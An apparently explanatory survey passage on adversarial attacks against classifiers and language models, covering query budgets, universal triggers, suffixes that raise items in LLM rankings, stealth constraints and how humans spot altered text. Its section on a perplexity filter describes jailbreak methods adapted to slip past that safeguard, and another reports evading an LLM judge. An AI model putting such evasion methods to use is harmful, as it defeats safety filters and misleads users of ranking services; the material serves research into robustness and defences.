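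The count also leaves out what the attacker learns during the search. If a model mapped inputs to outputs at random, no search could beat random draws, because one output would give no information about the next. Real models usually respond similarly to similar inputs, and their scores can show whether a candidate is getting closer. Even so, a search can fail to find inputs that produce the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton also tried gradient-based searches for inputs that produce a given token, allowing 65,536 model calls. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that such methods often find no input for the rarest tokens. Those searches had white-box access and needed only a single output token.

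### One change for many inputs

An attacker may also want a single change that works on many inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, call such a change a universal trigger. It is a short sequence of tokens that makes the model give a specific output when the attacker adds it to any input from a dataset. For inputs x_1 to x_n and added text u, the attacker's problem is to

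maximise F_t(x_1 + u) + F_t(x_2 + u) + … + F_t(x_n + u).

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) expresses the same idea as a loss to minimise, averaged over the dataset. The sum is convenient, but a higher sum can come with fewer successes. With two classes and three inputs, a trigger that gives target probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05 has a sum of 2.03 and succeeds twice, while one that gives 0.55 on every input has a sum of 1.65 and succeeds all three times. An attacker who needs the trigger to work on every input would do better to maximise the lowest probability, much as Li and colleagues' attacker concentrates on the worst case.

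Testing one trigger on n inputs takes n queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries covers only 20 triggers on 50 inputs each. Working triggers might also be very rare. If a random trigger worked on each input with probability 0.1, independently of the rest, only one trigger in ten billion would work on all of ten inputs.

The evidence suggests that successes on different inputs are far from independent. Wallace and colleagues found that a single word could be enough to mislead a classifier. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, their triggers cut accuracy on pairs where it does follow from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent. Longer triggers are more effective. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), a five-token trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2 to 2.4 per cent, and a ten-token trigger to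 0.4 per cent.

Those triggers were found using gradients. *FlipJev* (2026) instead used black-box search to find universal suffixes, with up to 2,000 queries per search. On questions about emails, 11 of 28 searches found a suffix that reliably reversed a confident answer. The median successful search took 1,287 queries, so a budget of 1,000 would have missed more than half of the successes. The success rate was still rising at 2,000 queries, so it is a lower bound for an attacker with a larger budget.

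### Raising one item in a ranking

Shops and search services increasingly use language models to rank products and documents, which gives sellers a reason to adjust their descriptions. A seller needs one chosen item to rise, so a ranking that is wrong in some other way is no use. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of raising an item's rank, using 729 items from five datasets. The lists had seven to ten items, and the attacker could change only the chosen item's description. Because these models favour some positions in a list, the researchers shuffled each list ten times and took the item's median rank.

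Their measure of success is the number of places the item rises, divided by the number of places between last and first. Moving from last to first scores 1 and staying put scores 0. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model:

| Method | Access to the ranking model | Average gain | Items moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gradient-based suffixes | Weights, but not the prompt in use | 0.013–0.031 | 0–10% |
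| One persuasive suffix, without feedback | None | 0.053 | 7% |
| Six best rewriting styles | None | 0.079–0.125 | 9–22% |
| Tree search over suffixes | About 74 queries per item | 0.179 | 24% |

In the tree search, a second language model proposes suffixes, the ranking model scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. Every suffix was scored on two orderings of the list, so 74 queries would cover about 37 suffixes. The method without feedback uses the same language model to write a single suffix, so the difference between its gain of 0.053 and the search's gain of 0.179 is a fair measure of how much the queries help. A gain of 0.179 is 1.6 places in a list of ten. About two-thirds of the items still ended below first place, including some that had risen, so an attacker who needed first place would have failed far more often than one who would accept any rise.

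The white-box attackers prepared their gradient-based suffixes with a different prompt from the one the ranking model later received, while the tree search queried the system with the actual prompt. The poor results for gradient attacks therefore do not show that such attacks are weak in general. The tree search's lead over the best rewriting style was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

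Results also varied with the ranking model and the evaluation script. The best rewriting style gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method gained more than 0.099. One set of gradient-based suffixes gained 0.25 under its developers' script but only 0.05 under the shared one, although the texts were identical.

Nimase and colleagues also tested how easily a platform could remove the altered descriptions. They used another language model to judge whether each description was trying to influence a ranking, and set its threshold so that it flagged 6 per cent of the original descriptions. It flagged 60 per cent of the tree search's suffixes, which left an average gain of 0.074. When a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the suffixes, the judge flagged 22 per cent and the gain fell from 0.177 to 0.136. Adding a filter for promotional keywords lowered it to 0.081. No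 attacker had tried to evade the judge, so one who did might do better. The benchmark uses one user search for each list, so it does not show whether an item would also move in other searches.

### What targeting costs in practice

There are few good measurements of targeted and untargeted attacks on the same discrete task. The attacks in the *TextAttack* collection are mostly untargeted. For tabular data, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 14 attacks designed only for targeted use and nine more that support both goals. But 40 of the 53 attacks on classifiers deal only with two classes, where the two goals are the same. Targeted search with label-only feedback is an active field for images. The leading methods use the geometry of the boundary between classes, according to *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks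 in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025). An attacker can start from an image of the target class and move gradually towards the original, but text can't be changed as smoothly.

A useful black-box comparison on text comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*. They attacked three classifiers that sort news stories into four classes. For the targeted version, they changed the goal and scored each substitution by how much it raised the target's probability, where the untargeted version used the fall in the correct class's probability. They also took some replacement names of people and places from stories in the target class. The attack success rates were:

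| Attacked model | Any error | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based convolutional network | 93.4% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Character-based convolutional network | 91.5% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 96.1% |
| Word-based recurrent network | 89.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 88.8% |

For the two word-based models, causing a particular error was almost no harder than causing an error of any kind. For the character-based model, the difficulty depended heavily on the target class. World was much harder to obtain than an error of any kind, and Sci/Tech was no harder. The number of changed words followed the same pattern. Causing an error of any kind in the character-based model took 3.6 changes on average, and reaching World took 9.1. The stories average 38 words, so the 10 per cent limit in *OASIS* would allow about three changes and probably rule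 out most of the successes for World.

Some targeted rates are higher than the untargeted rate for the same model, even though every targeted success is also an error. The different replacement names may explain part of this. The search is also greedy, and aiming at one class may sometimes lead it to errors it misses when it only tries to lower the probability of the correct class. Yang and colleagues measured success, changed words and similarity of meaning, but not how many extra queries targeting required.

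The gap is wider when there are more possible outputs. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) tested attacks on code2vec, which reads a block of program code and suggests a name for it from about 200,000 possibilities. Two other models had to pick the right variable for a gap in the code from at most five. The attacker could rename one variable or, in a second test on code2vec, insert an unused one. The figures are again success rates, and those for a chosen output from code2vec are averages over ten names, with the range in brackets:

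| Model and permitted change | Any error | Chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, rename a variable | 94% | 39% (17–90%) |
| code2vec, insert an unused variable | 78% | 17% (2–77%) |
| GGNN, rename a variable | 42% | 31% |
| GNN-FiLM, rename a variable | 16% | 12% |

With at most five options, requiring a particular wrong answer cut the success rate by about a quarter. For code2vec, it cut the rate by more than half when the attacker could rename a variable, and by more than three-quarters when the attacker could only add one, which is a weaker kind of change. The ten target names were all common in the training data, so rarer ones might be harder to obtain. These attacks also used gradients, but random variable names, with the same number of trials, caused an error in code2vec 66 per cent of the time. So errors of some kind are evidently very common among the candidates for that model.

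*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) shows that the success of a targeted attack depends heavily on which output the attacker demands. Its attack on a related model, code2seq, needs neither gradients nor a search. To make the model include a certain token in the name it suggests, the attacker renames a variable to that token repeated five times. With the largest training set, this worked in 35.6 per cent of attempts when the token was among the 10,000 most frequent in the training data, but in only 3.9 per cent when it could be any token. With a medium-sized training set, the rates were 39.1 per cent for the 3,000 most frequent tokens and 1.4 per cent for all tokens.

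## Keeping the altered input unnoticed

The code2seq attack renamed a variable to one token repeated five times, which any programmer reading the code would notice. An attacker who needs to avoid notice must also satisfy a stealth constraint. The number of successful candidates this constraint removes depends on what it measures and how strict it is.

In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on text into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar, and heavy misspelling leaves too few characters in common with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" avoids these faults, but a reader who knows Shakespeare would suspect that someone had altered the line.

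### Measures for text

The simplest measure is the number of changed words. In the 20-word text with five substitutes per word, a cap of three changes leaves 147,350 candidates, 4,850 with one or two changes and 142,500 with three (1,140 sets of three words × 125). That is about one in 25 billion of all the altered texts. But a cap treats all changes alike, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts the same as replacing it with "fine". Attackers who misspell words often use edit distance instead, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other.

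To measure meaning, attackers usually compare embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A minimum of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, 0.9 allows about 26 degrees, and 0.98 allows about 11. Some attacks limit the straight-line distance between embeddings instead. If every embedding has length one, the two constraints are equivalent, because |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

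An attacker can measure the similarity between a word and its substitute or between the whole original text and the whole candidate. For single words, many attacks use embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For whole texts, they use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into one embedding. For ordinary sentences, similarity scores from encoders match human ratings fairly well. On a standard benchmark, the correlation was 0.78 for the encoder in TextFooler and 0.87 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose.

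Grammar is easier to check, at least in principle. LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, applies thousands of hand-written rules for English. An attacker can run it on the original and the candidate, and discard the candidate if the program flags more errors in it.

For fluency, the usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text with tokens w_1 to w_n,

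perplexity = [1/P(w_1) × 1/P(w_2 | w_1) × … × 1/P(w_n | w_1, …, w_(n−1))]^(1/n)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to a token after seeing those before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Because this is an average, a long text can hide an odd word. Changing one token's probability to one in a million raises the perplexity of a ten-token text from 50 to about 135, but that of a 100-token text only to about 55. A filter can prevent this by checking short stretches of text separately.

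In the four-word example, suppose a fluency filter rejects every candidate that uses the synonym for d. The feasible set shrinks from 16 candidates to eight. The number that cause any error falls from seven to two, and the number that produce the target class falls from four to zero, because all four change both c and d. No search method can then find a targeted success, but an untargeted attacker can still succeed by changing a and b, with or without c.

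### Validity rules for tables

A row in a table has no grammar or fluency, but it can describe something impossible. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give rules for four datasets. Some fields cannot change at all, and others have a minimum and maximum. A field may accept only whole numbers or a fixed list of categories. Other rules connect several fields. In their loan data, the amount borrowed L, the interest rate R, the number of payments T and the instalment I must satisfy

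I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attacker lowers the loan to 9,000 and changes nothing else, the record becomes invalid, because the instalment should now be 298.93. The loan data has ten such relationships and 19 fields that cannot change. A network traffic dataset used to detect computers under an attacker's control has 360 such relationships and 324 fields that cannot change.

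If the rules captured every real-world condition, every record that satisfied them could occur. People who write rules by hand usually miss some conditions, so *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from the data automatically. One such rule would exclude a web page on which all the links are empty but a fifth of them lead to other sites. *CaFA* evaluates a set of rules by its soundness, which is how many impossible records it rejects, and its completeness, which is how many real ones it accepts. Rules that lack soundness make a model look easier to attack than it is, because some of the successful attacks could never happen, while rules that lack completeness make it look safer than it is.

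A valid record may still look strange. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, use four measures of how noticeable a change is: the number of changed fields, the distance between the old and new records, the size of each change relative to the field's usual spread, and the Mahalanobis distance. This last measure is

√[(x' − x) V^(−1) (x' − x)^T]

where x and x' are the two records as rows of numbers, the raised T turns a row into a column, and V is a table of how the fields vary together. Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.8, and the attacker changes each by one standard deviation. If both rise, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.05. If one rises and the other falls, it is 3.16, although each field has changed by the same amount.

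Realistic attacks can also take much longer. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that a realistic attack on text took about four to five times as long per example as an unrealistic one. For malware, an attack that altered actual program files took 45 seconds, 22,650 times as long as an unrealistic gradient-based attack.

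### Thresholds that match human judgement

An attack that constrains meaning can still change it if the thresholds are loose. In 2020, Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and a genetic attack, two leading attacks of the time that replaced words with synonyms. The genetic attack keeps a population of candidates and combines the best of them. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

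For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful adversarial texts and had ten people rate each one on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of the genetic attack's.

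They then looked for thresholds at which people would agree that the meaning was the same. This led them to require a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute, where TextFooler had required only 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the whole texts. They also added the grammar checker. They kept TextFooler's search and ran it against BERT again:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict constraints | Success, original constraints | Success, strict constraints |
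|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20 on every dataset. Most of the earlier successes had depended on substitutes that people would not accept.

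The threshold for the similarity of individual words reduced success rates the most. When the researchers removed it and kept the other two constraints, success rates recovered to between 53 and 87 per cent. Removing the threshold for whole texts instead brought them to between 23 and 45 per cent, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. Few words have a substitute with a similarity of at least 0.9, so the word threshold probably leaves many words with no substitute to try. A better search would not have helped much. On the single-sentence reviews, the genetic search raised the success rate only from 10.6 to 12.0 per cent, although it used 4,432 queries on average instead of 27.

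These results come from attacks that replaced single words with synonyms, tested against models of that period. An attacker can now ask a language model to rewrite a whole sentence, which can produce candidates that synonym replacement could not. In *OASIS*, Chen and colleagues achieved much higher success rates with a minimum similarity of 0.9, but this threshold cannot be compared directly with either of the thresholds from 2020 because a threshold's meaning depends on the similarity measure.

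### What readers notice

Morris and colleagues also showed people a mixture of original and altered single-sentence reviews and asked which ones a computer had changed. With TextFooler's original constraints, people were right 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They flagged 57 per cent of the altered texts and 19 per cent of the originals. The strict constraints reduced their accuracy to 58.8 per cent, so the altered texts were still somewhat recognisable.

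A much larger survey found similar levels of suspicion. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about more than 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. All nine replaced words, and every altered text had misled a classifier. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table gives the overall results and those for five of the attacks:

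| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |

Participants mislabelled 28 per cent of the altered texts and 11 per cent of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. In those cases, the model's changed answer may have been correct.

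CLARE, like BAE, takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit well in "The film was ___", which may be why readers of these texts did little better than chance at guessing the original label. TextFooler's texts kept their label much more often, but readers found them more suspicious. Fluency and meaning therefore need separate constraints. FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack, did fairly well on both, but readers still suspected nearly half its texts.

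Readers found texts more suspicious and less clear when more words had been changed, but they were no more likely to mislabel them. A cap on changes may therefore help to avoid suspicion but do little to preserve the correct label.

Automatic checks missed much of what people noticed. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7 per cent of the altered texts, while participants who saw a text next to its original reported new errors in 40.6 per cent.

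Dyrmishi and colleagues may have read one set of answers backwards when they concluded that grammar had little to do with suspicion. They asked readers whether each text respected the rules of grammar. Readers suspected 44.6 per cent of the altered texts for which the answer was yes and 73.0 per cent of those for which it was no. The researchers treated "yes" as a report of errors, which would make texts with errors less suspicious. If "yes" meant that the text was grammatical, as the question was worded, texts with errors were more suspicious. The results for individual attacks also suggest this. BERTAttack had the fewest texts with errors under the paper's interpretation, but the most texts with new errors when readers could see the original.

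Asking people to judge every candidate would cost too much for an attacker or someone testing a model. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per rating and collected ten ratings per text, or 60 cents per candidate. At that price, checking every query in an average genetic search would cost about $2,660 for each review attacked. Searches therefore rely on automatic measures, which are only proxies for a human reader.

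Searching with a proxy also makes the proxy's mistakes more common among the results. Suppose 1,000 candidates mislead a model, and a human reader would accept 50 of them. If the proxy passes all 50 and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the rest, it lets through 145 candidates. About two-thirds of these (95) would look wrong to the reader, even though the proxy classifies more than 90 per cent of the 1,000 correctly. Even human ratings depend on the question asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning is different.

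### A filter for unlikely text

Some attackers do not need to preserve an original text. Many attacks on the safeguards of language models add text of the attacker's choice to a request that the model should refuse, and the result may look like gibberish. A perplexity filter is meant to catch this. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built one from counts of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

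P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = (number of times w_(n−1) and w_n appear together) / (number of times w_(n−1) appears)

The filter adds one to its count of each pair of adjacent tokens, so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. It then calculates the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens (seven pairs) and rejects the text if any stretch reaches 38,276. This threshold was chosen so that 99.9 per cent of natural text would pass.

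The limit is loose. If five of the seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the other two each have a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is 10,000 and the stretch passes. If one of the five were also that rare, the perplexity would be 100,000 and the filter would reject the text.

The researchers tested five attacks on ten open-weight models with between one and 13 billion parameters, using 300 requests. They first ran each attack without the filter, then adapted it so that it searched only among texts that would pass. The success rates are averages over the ten models:

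| Attack | Without the filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gradient method (GCG) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN, fluent by design | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR, fluent by design | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST, fluent by design | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The filter stopped nearly all the texts that random search and the gradient method produced without adaptation, so testing only those texts would have made it look like an almost perfect defence. After adaptation, random search still did far better than the attacks designed to produce fluent text.

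The averages combine models with very different results. Adapting random search to the filter reduced its success rate from 0.82 to 0.63 on Llama2-7b, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on the newer Llama3.1-8b. Before it was adapted, random search already used token pairs that were more common against Llama3.1-8b than against Llama2-7b, so the filter restricted it less.

Random search lost only seven percentage points here, while TextFooler lost more than 70 under strict constraints. One reason is that the thresholds serve different purposes. The perplexity filter has to let almost all ordinary text through, so it can exclude only very unusual text. Morris and colleagues chose thresholds at which most people would agree that two texts meant the same. A stricter perplexity filter has a larger effect, but it also rejects more ordinary text. With a threshold that would reject 5 per cent of natural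 text, random search struggled to succeed on more than 25 per cent of requests to Llama2-7b, in a test with 50 requests.

The attackers also had very different amounts of freedom. As an invented example, suppose the strict constraints let an attacker replace only five words in a review, each with one acceptable synonym. That gives 2^5 = 32 candidates, including the original. An attacker who can fill 20 positions with any of 1,000 tokens has 10^60. Even if a filter rejected all but one in a billion of these, 10^51 would remain, so a constraint that eliminates nearly all candidates may still leave many that succeed.

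Adaptation does not explain the difference, since TextFooler also applied its constraints at every step. The two studies differ in other ways, including their models, goals and amount of computing, so we can't say how much each reason contributes.

Replacing the counts with a better language model may not make the filter stronger. When Boreiko and colleagues used Llama2-7b to calculate perplexity, adapted random search succeeded on 62 per cent of 50 requests, the same rate as against the simpler filter, though the search needed about 4.5 times as much computing. The simpler filter also works poorly in other languages, rejecting 0.3 per cent of the requests in English but 29 per cent of their German translations and 69 per cent of their Finnish ones.

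### Rejection and broken paths

The way an attacker imposes a constraint also affects the search. Most attacks on text discard any candidate that violates the constraint, which guarantees a feasible result and saves queries. But discarding a candidate can also prevent the search from reaching feasible candidates that lie beyond it.

Suppose that c and d in the four-word example are a noun and its verb, and that their synonyms differ from them in number, as when "film is" becomes "movies are". A grammar checker accepts both changes together but neither alone. This leaves eight candidates, including all four targeted successes, so random draws from them would succeed after two queries on average. But a search that starts with c and d unchanged will never succeed if it changes one word at a time and discards every text the checker rejects. To change both words, it would have to pass through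 a text with a grammatical error.

The loan formula creates the same problem. Changing the loan amount alone makes the record invalid, but changing the loan and the instalment together may work.

One remedy is to change several positions at once. In the 20-word text, this means choosing from 4,750 pairs of changes instead of 100 single ones. Another remedy is to repair a candidate after each change, for example by recalculating the instalment whenever the loan changes. The attack in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025), which uses only the model's predicted labels, does something similar. After each edit, it adjusts the record to valid values, so that a field for whole numbers never contains a fraction.

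### Adding a penalty

An attacker can also let the search pass through infeasible candidates but lower their scores. The problem then becomes to

maximise C_t(x') − μ × (total violation of the constraints)

where μ sets the price of a violation. Simonetto and colleagues give a recipe for turning rules into penalties. A rule that A must not exceed B has a penalty of A − B when A is larger and zero otherwise. A rule that A must equal B has a penalty of |A − B|, so the loan of 9,000 with the old instalment has a penalty of 33.21. If several rules must all hold, their penalties add up. If any one of them is enough, only the smallest counts.

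Choosing μ can be difficult. In the four-word example with the grammar rule and no limit on changes, suppose each violation subtracts μ from the objective. Greedy search again starts by changing a and b. Changing c then raises T by 0.05 but breaks the rule, so the search continues only if μ is below 0.05. If it does, it then changes d, which restores the grammar and raises T to 0.80.

If the filter that rejects the synonym for d replaces the grammar rule, the best feasible candidate has a T of 0.40, and adding d raises it to 0.80. Unless μ is at least 0.40, the search ranks a candidate that the filter would reject above the best feasible one. A μ low enough to reach the solution under the grammar rule is thus far too low to enforce the filter. The search may also submit infeasible texts, which someone monitoring the queries could notice.

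Simonetto and colleagues compared four ways of handling the rules when attacking neural networks. The first attack followed the gradient and ignored the rules. The second did the same and then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record nearby. The third included the penalty in the gradient. The last was an evolutionary search called MoEvA2, which treats misleading the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules as three separate objectives. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients. The percentages are shares of the original records:

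| Method | Loans: valid | Loans: misled the model | Loans: both | Network traffic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Repair with a solver afterwards | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty in the gradient | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Three objectives (MoEvA2) | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% |

The solver made a few loan records and every network traffic record valid, but none of those records still misled the model. The evolutionary search did far better, but its lead does not come only from the separate objectives, because it also searched differently from the others.

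Later work confirms that the weak results were partly due to the search. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that the penalty method could get stuck among invalid records. They repaired fields at every step, adjusted the step size and started from two different points. On the loan data, one network's accuracy stayed at 68.3 per cent under the old method, the same as without an attack, but fell to 0.2 per cent under the new one. On network traffic, with its 360 relationships, the new method still had no effect on any of five networks.

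Repairing a record after the search can also work if the search is better. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed a gradient attack that suits fields of different types and breaks fewer rules before the repair. Earlier researchers found success rates of at most 60 per cent under one kind of automatically extracted rule, and argued that such rules make models more robust. Under the same kind of rule, the new attack reached 87.6 per cent. A low success rate under a constraint may therefore mean that few solutions exist or that the search is bad at finding them.

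### Stealth as a second objective

A penalty combines success and stealth into one number, so the attacker must decide in advance how much stealth to trade for success. A multi-objective search treats them as separate objectives. MoEvA2 does this for tables, and it remained the leading search-based attack under such rules according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) do the same for text with HydraText, described in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*.

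HydraText keeps a collection of candidates and compares them on two main objectives, how far they mislead the model and how few words they change. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If they tie on both, the one closer in meaning to the original wins. The search discards beaten candidates, so it never keeps more than one for each number of changed words. At each step it picks one of the remaining candidates at random and tries adding a change, undoing one, and exchanging one for another.

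Every successful candidate gets the same top score for misleading the model, however confident the model is in its error. Successful candidates are therefore compared only on the number of changes and similarity of meaning. The final collection contains at most one successful candidate, so the attacker does not have to choose among several compromises.

This can get past {a, b}, the local optimum where greedy search with a limit of two changes got stuck in the four-word example. HydraText can keep both {a, b} and {a, b, c}, which exceeds that limit but has a higher T of 0.40. Exchanging b for d in the larger set gives {a, c, d}, which produces the target class. Undoing a then gives {c, d}, which also succeeds and changes only two words. HydraText chooses its steps at random, so it may take a while to find this route.

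With label-only feedback, HydraText uses the number of changed words as a rough guide to progress, because texts with more changes tend to be closer to misleading the model. GADe, an earlier method, instead finds any successful candidate, however different from the original, and then brings it closer to the original, accepting only candidates that still succeed. Like rejection, this can prevent the search from getting from one successful candidate to another, because every route between them may pass through unsuccessful ones. Against BERT on single-sentence film reviews, HydraText succeeded on 93.9 per cent of texts and GADe on 89.1 per cent. HydraText also changed fewer words, 9.1 per cent against 10.6, but used more queries, 955 on average against 544.

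Liu and colleagues also compared HydraText with PSO, which uses the same source of substitutes but tries only to mislead the model. Both had score feedback, and neither could change more than a quarter of the words. These are the results for BERT on news stories:

| Measure | PSO | HydraText |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.4% | 75.0% |
| Words changed | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.605 | 0.676 |
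| Perplexity | 387 | 219 |
| Queries | 5,126 | 1,357 |

HydraText did better on every measure, including success rate, so pursuing stealth did not make it less effective here. Its search directly optimises the number of changes and the similarity of meaning, which gives it an advantage on those two measures. Perplexity is a more independent test because neither method is designed to reduce it.

HydraText's texts also did better with human readers, although the study was small. Five volunteers judged the sentiment of altered film reviews, and their majority vote matched the original label for 78 per cent of HydraText's reviews, 67 per cent of PSO's and 63 per cent of GADe's. More than a fifth of HydraText's reviews had therefore changed in meaning enough for readers to label them differently, even though its search rewarded similarity throughout. On a scale from 1 (written by a machine) to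 5 (written by a person), HydraText's reviews averaged 3.59, between "not sure" and "more like human-written".

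## What each query reveals and what it costs

HydraText used about 1,400 queries on each of those news stories, and PSO used more than 5,000. Whether 1,400 is a lot depends on the minimum any search would need, which in turn depends on how much an attacker can learn from each answer. Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others because they attract attention.

### The fewest queries any search could need

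Theorists who study optimisation measure this kind of difficulty by black-box complexity. They assume that the searcher knows what sort of score function to expect, but not which one it will be. Let H be the set of possible functions, and let T(A, f) be the number of queries that a search method A makes on function f until it submits a best candidate. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines the black-box complexity of H as

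the minimum over A of the maximum over f in H of E[T(A, f)]

where E is the average over any random choices that A makes. In other words, it is the best worst-case expected number of queries. As Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, point out, this sets a limit for every kind of black-box search, from hill-climbing to evolutionary algorithms.

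The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the searcher knows beforehand. If H contains only one function, the complexity is one, because the searcher can submit that function's best candidate as the first query. Likewise, anyone who has seen the full table for the four-word example can get the target class with a single query.

The worst case is a needle in a haystack, where one candidate in a set S scores 1, all the others score 0, and the attacker doesn't know which one scores 1. A failed query rules out one candidate and reveals nothing else, so no strategy beats trying candidates in random order without repeats. The needle is equally likely to be at any position in that order, so the search takes (|S| + 1)/2 queries on average. With 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 1,048,576 candidates and the average is 524,288.5 queries.

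Suppose instead that the score counts how many of the 20 choices are right. The attacker can submit any candidate, then change one choice at a time and undo each change that lowers the score. This takes at most 21 queries. Doerr notes that the method works for any score in which each choice contributes its own fixed amount.

The attacker needs fewer than 21 queries. The count can take 21 values, so each answer provides at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits of information. Identifying one of 2^20 candidates takes 20 bits, which suggests a minimum of about five queries. When the number of choices n is large, the best methods need between about n/log₂ n and 2n/log₂ n queries.

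The same calculation gives a minimum of about 20 queries for the needle problem, where each answer is 0 or 1. That is far too low because the calculation assumes both answers are equally likely. The answer is almost always 0, so the first query provides only about 0.00002 bits on average.

NP-hardness is about computing time, so an NP-hard problem may still need few queries. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of people who all know each other. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs. A searcher can ask about each pair, work out the largest group from the answers, and submit it as query 4,951. Working it out might take an enormous amount of time, but black-box complexity counts only queries.

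The subset-sum model from the NP-hardness proof behaves the same way. Its score, −(total − G)², contains only terms for single words and pairs of words. An attacker who knows this can calculate the score of every candidate after querying the original text, each single change and each pair of changes. For 20 words with one substitute each, that is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 queries. The target score T in the four-word example also has this form, so 11 queries are enough to fill in all 16 rows.

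With real classifiers, the attacker doesn't know how many words interact at once. Allowing for interactions among three words would add 1,140 queries, for a total of 1,351. With five substitutes per word, allowing only for interactions between pairs would still take 4,851 queries.

### When only comparisons are visible

An attacker may learn only which of two candidates scores higher, not the scores themselves. Suppose four choices are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points when right. A score of 11 can only be 8 + 2 + 1, so only the choice worth 4 is wrong, and the attacker can submit the best candidate next. Learning only whether this candidate scored higher than another would reveal much less.

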